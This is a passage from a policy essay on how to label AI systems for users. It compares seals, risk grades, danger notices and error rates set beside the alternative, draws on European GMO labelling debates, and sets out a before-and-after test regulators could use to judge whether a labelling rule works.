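| 30% | 9.5% | 31% |
| 90% | 24% | 14% |

The seal is good evidence of safety under the strict test, but under the lax one, buyers who look for the seal pick worse systems than buyers who avoid it.

Certifiers paid by the developers they assess have a reason to be lax. A regulator could assign testers at random, pay them from a common fund and publish the names of systems that fail. It could also make the test compulsory for high-stakes uses, so that the results would not depend on which developers chose to apply. An AI seal also needs an expiry date, because a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight. These measures cost money, which would burden small developers most, and the cost is hard to justify for uses less serious than medicine, credit or policing.

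### Performance beside the alternative

People deciding whether to accept an AI system mostly need to know whether they would be better off without it. A comparative notice gives error rates for the system and for whatever they would get instead. For the Swedish breast screening trial, it could read: "With AI, screening found 81 of every 100 cancers. Two radiologists without AI found 74." A woman who dislikes AI could still refuse, but she would know roughly what she was giving up.

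People can use figures like these when the layout is simple. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, gave people advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Some people also got a one-page table showing how patients fared with and without each drug, while others got the usual small print. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68 per cent of those with the table chose the more effective one, compared with 31 per cent of the others. In the laboratory market described earlier, participants who saw each AI system's accuracy also avoided most of the bad systems.

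A developer could easily rig the comparison. It could compare its triage tool with an exhausted nurse, or test it on patients whose problems were unusually clear. It could also report missed emergencies but leave out the patients whom the tool wrongly moved to the front of the queue. Most systems have no fair comparison to report.

A rule could address much of this by specifying which alternative a tool must be compared with, which patients the comparison must cover, and that both kinds of error must be reported. Where no fair comparison exists, the notice should state this plainly: "Nobody has compared this tool with a nurse's judgement." This statement would also be informative, because tested systems wouldn't carry it, and it would give developers a reason to pay for a trial.

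### What users would see

The table uses invented wording and figures to apply the five designs to a photo filter, a shop's customer-service chatbot and a hospital tool that sorts emergency patients. Existing European rules would also require the chatbot to identify itself as AI.

| Design | Photo filter | Customer-service chatbot | Patient-sorting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split category | Nothing, but a public register lists the app | Nothing more, but a public register lists it | "This hospital uses a high-risk type of AI to sort patients" |
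| Danger notice and hidden record | Nothing visible; the file records the edit | "Check refund deadlines in your contract", shown when a customer asks about refunds | "Software helps decide how soon we see you. Tell a nurse if you feel worse" |
| Grade | A | C for accuracy | B for missed emergencies, with a detailed label for staff |
| Seal | None, since a test would cost more than it is worth | Seal for privacy and accuracy, if the shop applies | "Independently tested at this hospital in 2026" |
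| Comparison | Nothing | "Answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Our phone staff answer 88" | "Misses 12 emergencies in 1,000. Nurses alone miss 18" |

The filter would carry no visible notice under four of the designs and a harmless A under the fifth, so all five would spare it the penalty a bare AI label might bring. The designs differ more for the chatbot, which is mostly harmless but can occasionally cost a customer a few hundred euros. A notice that appears only when the customer asks about refunds seems the best fit, because she sees it when she can act on it and not when she asks for the opening hours.

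The "high-risk" notice is the least helpful to the patient. It accurately describes the kind of use, but it could frighten her away from a tool that misses fewer emergencies than the nurses do. The comparison would reassure her if the tool is good and worry her if it isn't, but the figures would be more useful to the manager who buys the software. Only the danger notice includes an instruction for the patient.

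No single design is enough. The strongest combination is probably a visible notice with comparative figures, required only for listed high-stakes uses, and a record for all other uses. Grades and seals are useful where buyers have several products to compare and a regulator can afford to test them all.

### A right to know whatever the risk

The most serious objection is that people may be entitled to know how something was made even if it is safe. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), a statement by Friends of the Earth Europe on the day of the vote, argues that consumers, farmers and food processors have lost their right to choose because the new plants "will be hidden from them". The European Parliament originally wanted labels for category 1 plants throughout the food chain, but national governments refused and Parliament gave way as part of a wider deal, according to the Council of the European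 Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's reasons* (2026).

Part of the statement is wrong or exaggerated. Farmers will see the seed label, and emergency powers and environmental liability rules still apply to category 1 plants. But the complaint about shoppers is reasonable. The public database lists plant varieties, and shoppers can't find out which variety of wheat is in a loaf of bread, so the database doesn't give them much of a choice.

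Many Germans would like that choice. In a survey by Buxel (2026), *Exploring future potential for Non GMO labelling*, 44 per cent called voluntary labels on NGT use very important and another 25 per cent somewhat important. VLOG, the association behind Germany's green "Ohne GenTechnik" (non-GMO) seal, already presents the seal as the answer. Its *Green diamond makes ‘without new genetic engineering’ clearly recognisable too* reports that 84 per cent of consumers think the seal is a good way to recognise food made without NGTs, but VLOG commissioned that research and benefits from the result. People can also easily call a label important in a survey when they don't have to pay for it.

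A free-from seal serves committed avoiders but makes them pay for the checking. Supporters of compulsory labels think the companies that use the technology should pay instead. Opponents usually object to the cost. *Mandatory or voluntary labeling of genetically modified foods* cites Bovay and Alston's argument that compulsory labels impose large costs for negligible benefit if consumers are indifferent to the information. The German survey suggests that many consumers aren't indifferent, so this argument is weaker in Europe than it might be elsewhere.

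People also dispute whether such a label could be enforced. Laboratories can't tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. The campaign group foodwatch (2025) answers that companies manage to distinguish their patented plants from competitors' products. Paperwork that follows the grain from the farm could support the label where laboratory tests can't, though it would cost money. Records of how a text was produced could do the same for AI labels, also at a cost.

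The right to know justifies giving people access to the information, and for AI it is especially strong when a machine is talking to them or has replaced somebody whose work they value. But it doesn't determine how prominent the information should be. A line among the technical details, or a code that opens the record for that exact product, would satisfy most people who care, without presenting AI as a hazard to those who don't. Even this doesn't avoid the label penalty entirely, since the labels in the German and Spanish survey put people off despite being on the back of the package.

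Whether that penalty is a problem depends partly on who bears it. A reader who turns down an AI-written novel affects only herself and the publisher's income, but a hospital that drops a good triage tool because of complaints decides for every patient, as the supermarkets did for milk drinkers. The right to know exists so that people can choose for themselves, so it gives less support to a label that leads institutions to choose for everyone.

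### One model with many uses

Every design so far assumes that someone knows what a system will be used for. A general-purpose model may write a birthday poem and later advise the same person on chest pain in the same chat window. A single grade for the model would average the risks of the two uses. Putting a danger notice on every conversation would warn people unnecessarily, but having no notices would leave the medical advice without a warning.

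Attaching the notice to the product solves part of this problem, because a company that builds a triage tool on a general model can test the tool for triage. For an all-purpose assistant, the notice would have to depend on the conversation, appearing when a user describes symptoms but not when they ask for a poem. It could show the assistant's error rate on medical questions beside a telephone nurse's, or state that nobody has tested the assistant for deciding who needs a doctor.

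This would work imperfectly. Software has to recognise the risky topic, which it could miss because people often mention the important symptom in passing. A provider can't test its model for every use, so a regulator would have to pick perhaps a dozen that are both common and dangerous. When people download a model's weights and run it themselves, there may be nobody to show them the disclosure. Disclosure can't do much for such models, so regulators would have to rely more on rules about what developers release.

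### Lobbying to be low-risk

Once a label marks danger, every company has a reason to get its products classed as safe. If companies succeed, the main effect is that a missing label becomes less reassuring. The informative label in the earlier example appeared on 180 of 200 high-risk systems and 80 of 800 low-risk ones. If the makers of half the labelled high-risk systems persuade the regulator to reclassify them and remove their labels, the share of labelled systems that are high-risk falls from 69 to 53 per cent. But the chance that an unlabelled system is high-risk rises from 2.7 to 13 per cent, so buyers who had learned to trust unlabelled systems would greatly underestimate their risk.

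Companies can also design products to fit the exemption, which may be more common than open lobbying. Bohle and colleagues expect the plant criteria to encourage this. The practice is harmful only when the criteria don't track risk. A manufacturer that removes sugar to avoid a warning, for example, does no harm.

Bare AI labels are harder to lobby against because a company either used AI or didn't. This is one reason to record all AI use, even if only some uses require a visible notice. To limit lobbying over which uses require one, the regulator could treat a listed use as high-risk until the developer proves otherwise, publish every exemption with its reasons, and automatically reverse an exemption after a set number of serious failures.

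Regular reviews would also help if they come soon enough. Under the plant law, the Commission must first report three to seven years after the first official decision, then evaluate the effect on consumer information two or three years later. A mistake could therefore last a decade, which for AI would span several generations of products.

### A test for regulators

A regulator that adopts any of these designs could test it by checking whether people distinguish more between high-risk and low-risk systems after the rule than before. To do this, the regulator would measure the uptake of both kinds in places with the rule and in similar places without it. The table uses invented figures for the share of eligible people who use each kind of symptom checker.

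| Place | Safer systems, before and after | Riskier systems, before and after | Safer users per riskier user, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 40% → 42% | 20% → 21% | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| "Uses AI" on everything | 40% → 30% | 20% → 15% | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Error rates beside the alternative | 40% → 39% | 20% → 13% | 2.0 → 3.0 |

The ratio in the last column is a better measure than the difference in percentage points, which shrinks from 20 to 15 under the bare label even though both kinds of system lose a quarter of their users and the mix stays the same. If the ratio rises more with the rule than without it, people are moving towards safer systems. If it stays the same while both kinds lose users, the label is only discouraging AI use. If it falls, the rule is making the mix worse.

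Many people don't choose the system they depend on, so the regulator should also measure how cautiously people use it. For a chatbot, this could be the share of users who check a medical answer with a professional. For a patient-sorting tool, it could be how much more often nurses overrule the software when it is wrong than when it is right. A good notice would widen that difference. A notice that made nurses overrule the software equally often in both cases would only add work and perhaps errors.

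The regulator must measure risk independently of the label and the legal category. Otherwise a company that won a low-risk classification would count as safe, and the test would confirm the assumptions behind the rule. The regulator would have to buy or borrow a random sample of products, including ones that don't mention AI, and have somebody measure how often they fail. Vermont's experience suggests that it should also take the first measurements before the public debate begins.

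The number of products limits such a study more than the number of users. Suppose the uptake of a typical product drifts by about 20 per cent over the period for unrelated reasons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in the ratio, the regulator would need around 140 safer and 140 riskier products in each place, which few markets have. Detecting a change as large as the one in the table would take only about ten of each. A regulator could therefore detect a label that works very well or one that badly backfires, but often could not be sure about anything in between.

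The regulator should decide in advance what result would make it change the disclosure rule. It should also record what people use instead of labeled AI systems and how often those alternatives go wrong.
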